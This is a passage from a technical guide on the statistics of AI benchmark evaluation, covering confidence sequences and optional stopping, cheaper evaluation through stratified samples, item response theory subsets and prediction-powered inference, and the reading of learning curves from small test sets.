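wealth = 1 / ( (n+1) × probability of exactly x correct out of n if the accuracy is m )

So the interval contains every m for which that binomial probability is greater than 1/(20(n+1)). A spreadsheet can find the two ends. For a score of 80%, this gives:

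| Questions | Wilson interval for one planned look | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67.0–88.8% | 59.1–93.5% |
| 200 | 73.9–85.0% | 69.5–88.3% |
| 500 | 76.3–83.3% | 73.3–85.7% |
| 2,000 | 78.2–81.7% | 76.6–83.2% |

The confidence sequence is 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide as the interval from one planned look, so reaching the same width takes roughly three times as many questions. That is a lot of extra questions for a single score, and someone who only needs a certain precision should instead fix the number of questions or stop when the interval reaches a chosen width. The sequence is worth using if a clear result could end the run much earlier, as when it rules out 50% after 25 questions.

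### On a fixed benchmark

The bets above assume independent questions from a population. For a fixed benchmark, the evaluator asks the questions in random order and updates the candidate value before each bet. Suppose the benchmark has 500 questions, the candidate accuracy is 50%, and the system has answered 160 of the first 200 correctly. If the candidate is true, exactly 90 of the remaining 300 answers must be correct, or 30%. The next bet therefore uses 0.3 in place of 0.5, and a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.35 instead of 1.25. The evidence builds up faster as fewer questions remain. The random order, which the evaluator controls, makes the bets fair without any assumptions about the questions.

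The guarantee fails if the questions aren't in random order. One model may be better at the questions that come early in a file and worse at the later ones, and a gambler who bets on it can reach $20 before the later questions offset its early lead. Developers who rerun a whole benchmark face a related problem, because the differences between questions are the same in every run. Simulations in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that methods built for independent questions can then report a difference between models that doesn't exist. The paper's method weights the bets so that advantages on some questions and disadvantages on others cancel out. With ten models on the school maths benchmark GSM8K, it settled 41 of the 45 pairwise comparisons after two complete runs.

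### What rank confidence sequences save and cost

Khosravi and Huo extend the betting method to whole rankings. For every pair of models, one gambler bets that the first will outscore the second, and another bets the reverse. The method drops a possible ranking once the gamblers who should be losing under it have an average wealth of $20. It reports only what all the remaining rankings share, such as "this model is in the top three". In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks, 1.6% of runs produced a false statement.

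Correcting for every comparison among 395 models only increases the number of questions per comparison about fivefold. The models form 155,630 ordered pairs, so the fast version of the method requires a wealth of about $3.1 million instead of $20. But wealth grows exponentially with the number of questions, and ln(3.1 million) is only five times ln 20.

Khosravi and Huo replayed the saved answers of 395 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, stopping each model's replay once the early-stopping method had determined whether the model belonged in the top three. This used about 340,000 answers instead of 5.5 million, or 6.2% of the full evaluation. Most of the saving came from models far from the top. Finding the top three among only the 20 best models took 31% of those models' answers. On WinoGrande, a reasoning benchmark with 1,267 questions, the method used 47% of the answers from all 395 models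 and still left about two models undecided.

Stopping early saves much less when you need a complete ranking. In a simulation of 20 models about 2 points apart, the complete ranking took 90% of the full run, compared with 22% for the top-three question.

A sequential method, which lets you look at the results at any time, has less statistical power early on than methods designed for one planned look. A quarter of the way through a benchmark, the single-look methods had detected up to 8 percentage points more of the real differences among the top 20 models. Halfway through MMLU, the sequential method had detected 50% of them, compared with 49% for the best single-look method.

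The halfway result makes the sequential method look better than it should, because that method accounts for the benchmark being finite, while the single-look methods treated the questions as a sample from a population. At half the benchmark, correcting for the limited pool cuts the standard error by 29%, so a single-look test with this correction would have settled more. Khosravi and Huo make the same point about the much larger lead they report at the end of the benchmark.

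### What optstop's savings mean

Inspect users can automate stopping with optstop, a package from the UK AI Security Institute. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested it in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions, with ten answers planned per question. The package would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the answers, and the scores from the remaining answers differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average.

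The main rule stops a run when its 97% Bayesian interval is less than 5 points wide. This rule stopped eight of the nine runs, with an extra check on the spread of the scores for those scored from 0 to 10. The ninth, also scored from 0 to 10, stopped because the package had estimated the spread of its scores precisely enough. No run stopped because its result was favorable, so the savings don't come from the harmful kind of peeking.

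However, the interval leaves out question noise. For right-or-wrong scores, optstop estimates the average success rate over the questions in the test, although Pilditch calls this a population mean. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the run stopped after 815 answers to 198 questions, with an accuracy of about 50%. Even 815 answers to 815 different questions would give a 97% interval 7.6 points wide for the population, so a 5-point interval can't include question noise. If questions and answers each contribute half the variance, the interval for new questions should be about 12 points wide.

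Pilditch's simulation supports this. Its 94% intervals contained the population accuracy only about 80% of the time, which Pilditch attributes to small samples. With ten answers per question, the variation in simulated success rates made question noise as large as answer noise. An interval that includes only answer noise is then too short by a factor of √2, which would give 82% coverage and an average width of 7.1 points. The simulated intervals averaged 7.0 points.

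Stopping early still saves many answers with little loss of precision. Under the same even split, the standard error for new questions on GPQA Diamond would be 2.8 points after 815 answers and 2.6 after all 1,980. The last 1,165 answers would reduce it by only 0.2 points because they went to questions the model had already answered. An evaluator can use the package to cut repeats, but should compute the reported interval from the question averages if the claim extends beyond the test's own questions. The 57% to 97% savings also depend on having planned ten answers per question, and a plan with one answer per question has far less to cut.

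Stopping early needs more caution when successes are rare, because a system that has failed every question so far gets a deceptively narrow interval. When the estimated accuracy is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In a simulation with a success rate of 0.65%, the run without this safeguard stopped after 120 answers, with an estimate of 2.7%. The run with the safeguard continued to 910 answers, and its estimate was 0.8%.

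### Don't stop because the interval has levelled off

optstop also has a fallback rule, which fits a line to the latest interval widths and stops when the slope is close to zero. Pilditch intends it for runs where reaching the target width would take too many answers. But the width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and therefore always levels off, just as the running accuracy does, whether or not the estimate is precise.

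At an accuracy of 50%, an ordinary 97% interval is still almost 10 points wide after about 490 questions, but from then on it shrinks by less than 0.1 points per ten questions. Pilditch tested the fallback with this threshold and target widths of 5, 1 and 0.5 points. It skipped 75% to 81% of the answers whatever the target, so runs with a 0.5-point target stopped at about the same point as runs with a 5-point target.

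The default threshold is a hundred times stricter, and the fallback would not have stopped any of the nine runs. If the fallback does stop a run, the evaluator should report that the evaluation missed its target and give the width it reached. Running out of budget is a good reason to stop, but the estimate will be less precise than planned.

### The Bayesian argument that stopping rules don't matter

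Pilditch justifies repeated checking with the Stopping Rule Principle, a long-standing argument in Bayesian statistics. If a system answers 40 of 50 questions correctly, the probability of that sequence of answers is p⁴⁰(1−p)¹⁰, where p is the system's true accuracy. That probability is the same whether the evaluator planned 50 questions or stopped at 50 because the score looked good. A Bayesian interval depends only on this probability and the prior distribution, so the reason for stopping doesn't change the interval.

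The argument is correct, but it doesn't guarantee coverage at every true accuracy. If the true accuracies of many systems follow the prior, 95% of their 95% Bayesian intervals contain the true accuracy, even if the evaluator stops each run at a convenient moment. But for a system with one particular accuracy, the intervals can miss much more than 5% of the time, and optional stopping makes this worse.

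The prior therefore matters a great deal when many of the changes tested have no effect. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 changes to a prompt and 500 have no effect. If the developer runs one planned test on each, about 12 of those 500 will look like significant improvements. If the developer checks each one up to 100 times and stops at the first good result, more than 90 will. A Bayesian analysis with a smooth prior gives an effect of exactly zero no probability and goes wrong in much the same way. A prior that gives "no effect" a probability of 50% would prevent most of these errors, but few evaluators use one.

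The principle also requires a prior that is fixed before the data are collected. Pilditch notes that optstop's rule for when to stop repeating an individual question breaks this condition, because the prior it uses depends on the answers so far. No stopping principle can correct for a model that leaves out question noise.

### Plan a few looks in advance

Medical trials have long used a less demanding method than the confidence sequence. Researchers plan a small number of looks at the results before the trial ends and use a stricter threshold at each, so that the total risk of a false alarm stays at 5%. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives a threshold of 1.07% for ten looks. Miller's table gives 1.4% for five looks and 1.8% for three.

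*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two standard plans. Pocock's uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first and close to the usual 5% at the end, so a trial that runs to its full length needs only slightly more patients than one with a single look. For example, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for an intensive care trial, has three looks with thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. The two extra looks raised the number of patients from 546 to 560.

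The same plan works for comparing two models. In the earlier calculation, detecting a 3-point difference between models with 80% accuracy took about 1,400 shared questions. Using these three thresholds raises the maximum to about 1,440, with looks after 480, 960 and 1,440 questions. If the true difference is 3 points, the evaluation stops by the second look about half the time and uses roughly 1,200 questions on average. If it is 6 points, the evaluation stops at the first look more than half the time.

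Stopping early exaggerates the difference between the models. To pass the first threshold, the measured lead after 480 questions must be at least 5.8 points, almost twice the true lead of 3. The conclusion that one model is better is sound, but estimating the lead's size requires fresh questions or the full run.

Planned looks need far fewer questions than a confidence sequence, but only if the evaluator keeps to the schedule. They also rely on the normal approximation, so the first look should wait until the model has answered more than a few dozen questions. A confidence sequence is better for a leaderboard that people check at unpredictable times.

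### A procedure

1. **Write down the stopping rule before the run.** State the claim, the largest number of questions you can afford and everything that may end the run early. Decide whether the claim is about these questions or about others like them.
2. **Put the questions in random order,** keeping clusters together, and give every system the same order.
3. **If you only need precision, stop on width.** Use a Wilson interval for single answers, or an interval based on question averages if each question has several answers. Set a minimum of about 100 questions so that a lucky start can't end the run.
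4. **If a good or bad result may end the run, plan two or three looks** with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. Use a confidence sequence if you can't commit to a schedule.
5. **Check for technical faults as often as you like.** If you change the prompt or the grader after seeing scores, start again with fresh questions.
6. **If you have already stopped at a convenient moment, use the wider interval.** The binomial formula above needs only the number of questions and correct answers, so it also works afterwards. A score of 160 out of 200 then has an interval of 69.5% to 88.3%, not 73.9% to 85.0%.
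7. **Report how the run ended:** the rule, the number of looks, the planned and actual numbers of questions, and the kind of interval.

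## Use selected questions or earlier results to need fewer

An evaluator who draws questions purely at random ignores much of what they know about a benchmark, such as each question's topic and difficulty, and sometimes how hundreds of earlier models answered it. This information can make a score more precise without extra questions, but some ways of using it introduce an error that the confidence interval doesn't include.

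### Draw from every level of difficulty

A random draw of 200 questions may happen to contain too many easy ones. Stratified sampling prevents this. The evaluator divides the benchmark into groups (strata), draws a fixed number of questions at random from each, and weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the benchmark. With W_h for the share of group h, p_h for the accuracy in it and n_h for the number of questions drawn from it:

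variance = Σ W_h² × p_h(1−p_h) / n_h

If every group gets questions in proportion to its size, this is the average of p_h(1−p_h), weighted by the groups' shares, divided by n. The ordinary variance p(1−p)/n is larger because it also contains the variance of the group accuracies around p. Stratification removes only that part, so it helps only if accuracy differs a lot between groups. Here are four ways to draw 200 questions from a large benchmark with three equal groups and an overall accuracy of 80%:

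| Accuracy in the three groups | Questions from each | Standard error (points) | Worth this many random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Left to chance | 2.8 | 200 |
| Topics: 85%, 80%, 75% | Equal numbers | 2.8 | 202 |
| Difficulty: 99%, 90%, 51% | Equal numbers | 2.4 | 274 |
| Difficulty: 99%, 90%, 51% | 22, 67 and 111 | 2.1 | 356 |

Grouping questions by topic barely helps here because the system does about equally well on every topic. Grouping them by difficulty, which the evaluator can take from earlier models' results, helps much more. The last row uses the best division of questions among the groups, with n_h proportional to W_h√(p_h(1−p_h)). This assigns few questions to the easy group because nearly every answer there is correct.

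The weights are essential when the sample has unequal numbers of questions from each group. A simple average over the 200 answers in the last row would give about 69%, because more than half of the questions come from the hardest group.

Unequal numbers also carry a risk if the guessed accuracies are wrong. If the system scored 80% in all three groups, the division into 22, 67 and 111 would have a standard error of 3.5 points, worse than an ordinary random draw, though the score would still be right on average. Proportional numbers carry almost no such risk and are the better default.

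### Item response theory

Instead of sampling from every group, one can look for the questions that reveal most about a system. Item response theory, which comes from school and aptitude testing, gives each system an ability θ and each question two numbers, α and β. The probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αθ + β))

A question with a higher β is harder. One with a higher α is better at separating strong systems from weak ones, because the probability of a correct answer rises more steeply with ability. Fitting the model to the answers of many earlier systems gives α and β for every question.

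A question's Fisher information, α²p(1−p), is the standard measure of how informative it is about a system's ability, where p is the system's chance of answering correctly. For the same α, a question with a 50% chance is as informative as about five questions with a 95% chance. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes two ways to use this measure to build a fixed subset. One takes the questions with the highest total information across the earlier models. The other adds one question at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the remaining uncertainty about those models' abilities. An adaptive test instead chooses questions separately for each model, based on its answers so far.

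Even a precise estimate of ability has to be converted into an estimate of accuracy using the fitted model, because a system that scores 80% on the whole benchmark may score 50% on the most informative questions.

### How tinyBenchmarks estimates MMLU from 100 questions

In *tinyBenchmarks*, the best-known use of this idea, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated accuracy on MMLU from 100 of its roughly 14,000 questions. They had results for 395 models on every question and used three quarters of them to fit a version of the formula in which θ and α have several dimensions, for different kinds of ability.

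They then grouped questions with similar α and β into 100 clusters and took the most central question of each. A new model answers these 100, which gives an estimate of its abilities and so a predicted chance of success on each of the other 13,900 questions. One estimate of its accuracy adds the correct answers to these predicted chances and divides by the total number of questions. Another is the score on the 100 questions, each weighted by the size of its cluster. The final figure is a mixture, in which the score's weight is:

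λ = b² / (v/n + b²)

Here v/n is the variance of the score and b is the typical bias of the predictions, measured on earlier models. The mixture gives most of the weight to the predictions when there are few questions, and shifts it to the score as the number of questions grows.

The average error on MMLU was about 2 points, and the error stayed within 4 points for all but one very weak model. At an accuracy of 60%, a random set would need about 380 questions to match that average. The results also held when the test models were the newest quarter of the 395. But Polo and colleagues noted that if the formula fits badly, adding questions doesn't fully remove the bias in the predictions. They expected larger errors for models that solve hard questions but fail easy ones, and after a rapid rise in capabilities. They advised refreshing the subset from time to time.

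### Tests on stronger models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested that weakness directly. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. In one test, the new models were a random quarter of all models, so they resembled the ones used to build the method. In the other, the method learned from the weaker half of the models and had to estimate the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in points for four of the methods:

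| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks mixture | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Predictions corrected with a random sample | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, simple regression on a random sample did better with 50 questions than the carefully chosen subset. The regression learns from earlier models how answers to the sampled questions predict the full score. Most of the gain therefore came from learning this relationship, and choosing the questions carefully contributed little.

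For stronger models, the regression was off by 13.6 points with 50 questions and still by 11.1 with 200. Four times as many questions hardly reduced the error, so the error is bias. The tinyBenchmarks mixture degraded far less, but it no longer beat a random sample.

This test is harder than most real cases, because evaluators usually have results from models nearly as strong as the new one. That may be why tinyBenchmarks did well on the newest models in its own paper. Zhang and colleagues also overstate the advantage of random sampling when they write that it beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions. In their own averages for similar models, random sampling had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, while the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50.

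Later tests also found no reliable advantage for selected questions over random ones. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 70 benchmarks, keeping between 2% and 50% of the questions. On the 44 text benchmarks, the average error was 3.65 points for tinyBenchmarks and 3.47 for random subsets. The comparison used only five earlier models to build each subset, though, while tinyBenchmarks was designed for hundreds. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) chose questions by Fisher information and checked how well they recovered the full ranking of 12 models. Neither of its two selection rules reliably beat random choice at any subset size.

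A random subset that happens to be easy raises every model's score, so testing more models on it doesn't average the error out. Ling and colleagues address this with BestRand, which, like stratification, rules out lopsided subsets. It runs a few cheap models on a large pool of questions, draws many random subsets from the pool, and keeps the one on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. This lowered the average error on text benchmarks from 3.47 to 2.92 points, about as much as using 40% more random questions would.

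Selected questions are better for ranking systems than for predicting their scores. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Across the selection methods tested, the best rank correlation with the full benchmark was at least 0.90 in every kind of test, including new agents running in unfamiliar software. Score predictions held up much worse in unfamiliar software, where the share of the variation between agents that they explained fell from 90% to 65%. As with the maths templates earlier, shifts that affect all systems alike leave the ranking unchanged. The rankings also agree partly because the full benchmark includes the selected tasks. The 30% to 70% rule needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and one of the benchmarks, SciCode, had only four.

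Such subsets also become less useful as models improve, because questions of medium difficulty become easy. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of these methods, recommends testing subsets on newly released models and updating them when they no longer distinguish between models.

### Correct the predictions with a random sample

The fourth row of the table comes from a method that uses predictions without having to trust them. The evaluator predicts the outcome of every question in the benchmark, from earlier models' results or from a cheaper model, and then scores a random sample. With f for the prediction, x for the actual outcome, N for the size of the benchmark and n for the size of the sample:

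estimate = (1/N) Σ f (all questions) + (1/n) Σ (x − f) (scored questions)

The first term is the predicted accuracy. The second is the average prediction error in the sample, which estimates the average error over the whole benchmark because the sample is random. If the predictions are 10 points too high, the second term is −10 points on average and cancels this error. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

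The noise comes only from the second term, so the variance is about Var(x − f)/n instead of p(1−p)/n. When the predictions are good, the errors x − f are small and vary little.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the new model's true accuracy is 80%, and the evaluator scores 200 questions. An earlier model's results serve as predictions. The two models agree on 90% of questions, the new one alone solves 7% and the old one alone solves 3%, so the old one's accuracy is 76%. For comparison, the table includes predictions made by tossing a coin:

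| Method | Average estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the 200 answers | 80% | 2.8 |
| Earlier model's results fill the gaps, no correction | 76.1% | 0.04 |
| Earlier model's results, corrected | 80% | 2.2 |
| Earlier model's results, corrected and weighted | 80% | 2.0 |
| Coin tosses, corrected | 80% | 4.5 |
| Coin tosses, corrected and weighted | 80% | 2.8 |

Filling the gaps gives a score that barely varies but is almost 4 points too low. An interval based on its spread would run from about 76.0% to 76.2% and almost never contain the true accuracy. The corrected estimates are right on average even when the predictions are coin tosses, though such poor predictions make them noisier.

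Weighting the predictions avoids even that drawback. The weight, which multiplies every prediction, is the covariance of f and x divided by the variance of f, estimated from the scored questions. The variance becomes p(1−p)(1−r²)/n, where r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. In the example, r is 0.71, so 200 scored questions give about the same precision as 400 would without predictions. If the predictions are coin tosses, r and the weight are near zero, and the estimate is close to the plain average.

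Predictions fitted to the scored answers will match those answers too well, so the correction will be too small. The evaluator can avoid this by splitting the scored questions into several parts and predicting each part from the others.

*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) does this with a table of earlier models' scores, using patterns in the table to fill in the new model's missing entries. On five benchmarks, its 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. When the evaluator scored a small share of the questions, the intervals for single scores were on average over 20% narrower than ordinary ones. Ordinary intervals would need at least 50% more questions to be that narrow. Filling in the missing entries without the correction did not give valid intervals and sometimes increased the error. The gain was largest with a random selection of earlier models and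 smallest, though still positive, with the weakest models.

Correction helps less with stronger models, but the estimate stays sound. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, correction reduced the average error by 30% for similar models and by 13% for stronger ones, with 50 questions each.

These gains are largest when estimating accuracy on a fixed benchmark. When estimating accuracy on a wider population of questions, sampling noise from the benchmark's N questions adds p(1−p)/N to the variance, however good the predictions are. With 10,000 questions, this hardly matters. With 500, the weighted estimate in the example would have a standard error of 2.4 points for the population, compared with 2.8 for the plain average.

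### Let earlier answers choose the next question

The correction also works if some questions are more likely to be chosen than others. If a question has probability q of being chosen, its prediction error gets a weight of 1/(Nq), so a question half as likely to be chosen counts twice as much. The evaluator can therefore favor questions with uncertain outcomes, where predictions are most likely to be wrong.

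Wu and colleagues combine this with predictions that improve after every answer. They used the results of 2,200 older models to evaluate 2,200 newer ones. On the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, 1,500 answers gave a confidence interval as narrow as 7,515 answers to questions drawn with equal probability. Coverage stayed near 95% for models of all release dates and accuracies. These figures are for estimating accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. For estimating accuracy on a wider population of such questions, the same 1,500 answers would be equivalent to about 4,600 random ones. The gain was small when only 0.1% of the older results were available.

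These intervals are valid when the number of answers is fixed in advance. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) turn the same estimator into a confidence sequence, which lets the evaluator check the interval after every answer. The gambler now bets on the corrected estimate from each new question instead of the raw outcome. In simulations with 500 questions, they counted how many answers each of several rules for choosing questions needed to reach a given interval width.

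No rule was best throughout, and choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes beat the adaptive rules. In one construction, the adaptive rule did much worse than uniform choice even when given the exact chance of success on every question. This happens because of the weight 1/(Nq). A question with a tenth of the usual probability of being chosen counts ten times as much when it comes up, so the gambler must bet little enough to avoid going broke on it. For a candidate accuracy of 50%, the largest safe stake falls from 0.67 to about 0.10, and the evidence builds up more slowly. The simulated models were artificial, but the effect follows from the formula and is a reason to avoid very small probabilities.

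*CELEUS* (2026) tests a similar method on real language models. Small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters provide the predictions for much larger ones, and the run stops when the 95% interval is 5 percentage points wide, or 2.5 to each side. In a simulation, the interval at the stopping point missed the true value 2.1% of the time, below the permitted 5%. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it 16.1% of the time. Cer-Eval groups similar questions, much like stratified sampling, but it uses the same answers to form the groups and to calculate the interval.

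The number of scored questions before stopping, as a median over runs, was:

| Benchmark | Confidence sequence without predictions | Same signal as CELEUS, but no predictions and uniform choice | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The overall saving is 54% to 62%. On SST-2 and AG News, most of it comes from the method in the middle column, which makes better use of the answers already scored in a finite pool. Predictions and adaptive choice together save a further 18% to 37%.

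Even so, an evaluation planned to check its result only once needs at most 1,537 questions for the same width, so CELEUS is worth using only if the evaluator needs to check at any time. CELEUS also allows for the pool being a sample from a population, and that allowance alone is wider than 0.05 for pools of fewer than about 3,500 questions. The MMLU pool had 115,700, including many outside the usual test set. CELEUS reduces marking but not computing, because its selection rule requires the large model to answer every question first. The methods of Fisch and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues also avoid generating answers to questions that aren't selected.

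### Steady and biased, or corrected

With very few questions, a biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. In the earlier example, filling the gaps gives an error of about 4 points however many questions the evaluator scores. The corrected and weighted estimate has a standard error of 4 points at about 50 scored questions, so filling the gaps is closer on average only when the evaluator scores fewer than that. In practice, nobody knows the bias for a new model. The mixture in tinyBenchmarks is meant to balance the two errors, but it uses a bias b measured on earlier models, which fails when the new model is different.

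A curated subset is therefore reasonable for frequent checks that look for changes between versions of one model, if those versions resemble models with full results. For a published score, a safety threshold or a model stronger than its predecessors, the evaluator should use a random sample, with corrected predictions if good records exist. A team that relies on a curated subset can also occasionally score 200 random questions and compare the two estimates. At an accuracy of 80%, a gap of more than about 6 points is a sign that the subset needs replacing, though this check would miss a smaller bias.

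## Read curves of accuracy against training data when the test set is small

A learning curve plots a system's accuracy against the number of training examples or, for one long training run, the number of training steps. Each point belongs to a differently trained model, so a rise can be a real improvement, unlike in a plot of running accuracy, where the system stays the same and the line moves only because of sampling noise. A rise in a learning curve can also be noise, because each point is still an estimate from a limited set of questions.

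The true curve usually rises and then levels off, since more data removes some errors but not those caused by an ambiguous task or an unsuitable kind of model. There are exceptions, so an odd-looking dip isn't necessarily noise. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, concludes that researchers still don't understand much of how these curves behave.

### The same questions or new ones at every point

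Suppose a model's true accuracy rises from 60% to 80% as its training data grows, and each point on the curve is based on 50 questions. The measured curve might look like this:

| Training examples | True accuracy | Same 50 questions throughout | New 50 questions each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| 200 | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| 400 | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| 800 | 78% | 84% | 84% |
| 1,600 | 80% | 86% | 76% |

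When every point is measured on the same test questions, the curve is smooth but 6 points too high because this set happened to be easy, and the plot doesn't reveal the error. In practice, an easy set wouldn't raise every point by exactly the same amount. With new questions at each point, the errors are about as large but vary, so the curve is jagged and someone might wrongly conclude that the last 800 training examples made the model worse.

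Using new questions at each point also makes real gains harder to see. The true gain from 400 to 800 examples is 4 points, but with new questions the second score will be lower than the first about 28% of the time. If both models answer the same questions and disagree on 10% of them, this happens only about 12% of the time. Using the same questions is therefore better for judging the shape of the curve, but the curve's height is as uncertain as any score on 50 questions. If it is practical to collect more answers, it is best to ask all 250 questions at every point.

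### Two training runs on SWE-bench Verified

Wang's comparison of two training runs, mentioned earlier, used the same 500 programming tasks throughout training. Run B's curve was above run A's at every step. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a set of tasks that happened to suit B would have favored it every time.

Resampling the tasks separately for each run showed no meaningful difference, because A came out ahead in many of the resamples. Pairing the runs by task gave a z of 1.7, just short of significance, and averaging over five checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

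Averaging helped so much because almost all the noise in the difference came from the answers. The standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth as large. If the standard error from the answers is 1 with one answer per task, the total standard error is √(1 + 1/36), or 1.01. Averaging five answers per task reduces the total to √(1/5 + 1/36), or 0.48. If the gap stays the same, z should rise from 1.7 to about 3.6, which is close to what Wang found.

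When answer noise dominates, as it did here, the wobble in a training curve gives a fair estimate of the total noise. Otherwise it underestimates the total, as the spread between repeated runs does.

Averaging the scores of several checkpoints estimates their mean accuracy, so on a steeply rising curve the result will be lower than the final checkpoint's accuracy.

### Training seeds

A significant difference between two trained models doesn't prove that one training method is better. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed controls them. Another seed gives a different model, which may have a different true accuracy.

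Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed had no effect on true accuracy, about 5% of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. Wang found more than that on nq, a question-answering benchmark, and fewer on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The effect of the seed therefore depends on the benchmark, and with some seeds training fails completely.

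A seed can make a model better or worse on many questions at once, so asking more questions doesn't average its effect out. Write T for the variance of true accuracy between training runs, and V and A for the question and answer variances as before. If R runs each answer the same n questions once, the average accuracy has this variance:

Var(average accuracy) = V/n + A/(nR) + T/R

If a test has 500 questions, accuracy is 80%, V and A are both 0.08, and the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the standard error is 2.7 points with one run, 1.6 with five and 1.4 with twenty. More runs can't bring it below 1.3 points, because they all use the same questions.

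Many charts base their band only on the spread between seeds, which leaves out the V/n term. With five runs, that band would give a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 1.6. Variation between seeds doesn't matter if the claim is about one released model rather than the method that produced it.

### When 25 test cases hide the curve

Outside language models, people often have only one small collection of labeled cases for both training and testing. Beleites and colleagues studied how this affects a learning curve, using their classifiers for five types of cells. They retrained the classifiers as the training data grew from a few cells of each type to 25 of each. They tested the models with cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the small data set in turn and trains on the rest, and also on a large separate test set. The models were identical, so any difference between the two curves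 came from the test cases.

In one simulated data set, the models recognized white blood cells exceptionally well after only 4 to 10 training cells, but the cross-validated curve dipped twice in that range. For BT-20, a line of breast cancer cells, the curve went up and down with each added cell until there were nine training cells. On real spectra, the cross-validated curve roughly followed the true one for the two easier cell types but had the wrong shape for BT-20.

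Trained on 20 cells of each type, the models recognized about 90% of white blood cells and two thirds of BT-20 cells. But at an accuracy of two thirds, a score on 25 cells has a standard error of 9.4 points, enough to hide most of the steps in the curve. Repeating the cross-validation 100 times didn't reduce this error, because every repeat used the same 25 cells.

A small test set also makes it harder to detect a later model's improvement. Suppose the old model recognizes 75% of BT-20 cells and was tested on 25, and a new model recognizes 90%. Beleites and colleagues calculated that an unpaired comparison then has at most 62% power, even with unlimited test cells for the new model. Their approximation is optimistic for small samples, and an exact binomial calculation gives 44%. With equal numbers of test cells, 80% power requires at least 100 per model. A paired comparison could need fewer,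 but it requires testing both models on the same cells.

### Split 120 labeled cases

Suppose a team has 120 labeled cases and wants to know how accurate a model trained on all of them would be. Every case used for testing is one less for training, so a larger test set gives a more precise score for a worse model. For illustration, let the true accuracy after m training cases be 90 − 600/m percent, which is 85% for all 120. A single random split then gives:

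| Training / test cases | True accuracy of the trained model | Shortfall from 85% (points) | Standard error of the score (points) | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 60 | 80.0% | 5.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 84 / 36 | 82.9% | 2.1 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 96 / 24 | 83.8% | 1.3 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 108 / 12 | 84.4% | 0.6 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. It is smallest with roughly 60% to 70% of the cases in training, but none of the splits is good. If the team deploys the model trained on 84 cases, its score is an unbiased estimate of that model's accuracy, but the team gives up 2.1 points of accuracy by training on fewer cases. Most teams therefore retrain on all 120 cases afterwards.

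Real scores from tests of this size are just as unstable. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, looked at a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans, with two test sets of 30 and 28 people. An entry's scores on the two sets differed by up to about 15 points in either direction. Varoquaux halves this difference to get the error of one score, but if the two errors are independent, the right divisor is √2, which gives about 11 points.

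The split must also keep related cases together. Beleites and colleagues had spectra from five donors or five batches of cultured cells for each type. They compared a random split of the spectra with one that held out whole donors and batches:

| Cell type | Recognized with a random split | Recognized with whole donors or batches held out |
|---|---|---|
| Red blood cells | 99% | 97% |
| White blood cells | 97% | 87% |
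| BT-20 breast cancer | 75% | 38% |
| MCF-7 breast cancer | 91% | 31% |
| OCI-AML3 leukemia | 89% | 30% |

Guessing would give about 20% accuracy. The random split made the models look good at recognizing cancer cells because they had trained on other cells from the same batches. A learning curve built on such a split can rise convincingly even when the model learns almost nothing that carries over to a new batch.

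### What cross-validation gains

Cross-validation makes better use of a small collection. In the ten-fold version, the team divides the 120 cases into ten folds of 12, trains on nine, tests on the tenth and repeats until every fold has been the test set once. Each model trains on 108 cases, so the shortfall is only 0.6 points, and the score is based on all 120 cases. If the outcomes were independent, the standard error would be 3.3 points, less than half that of a single 96/24 split.

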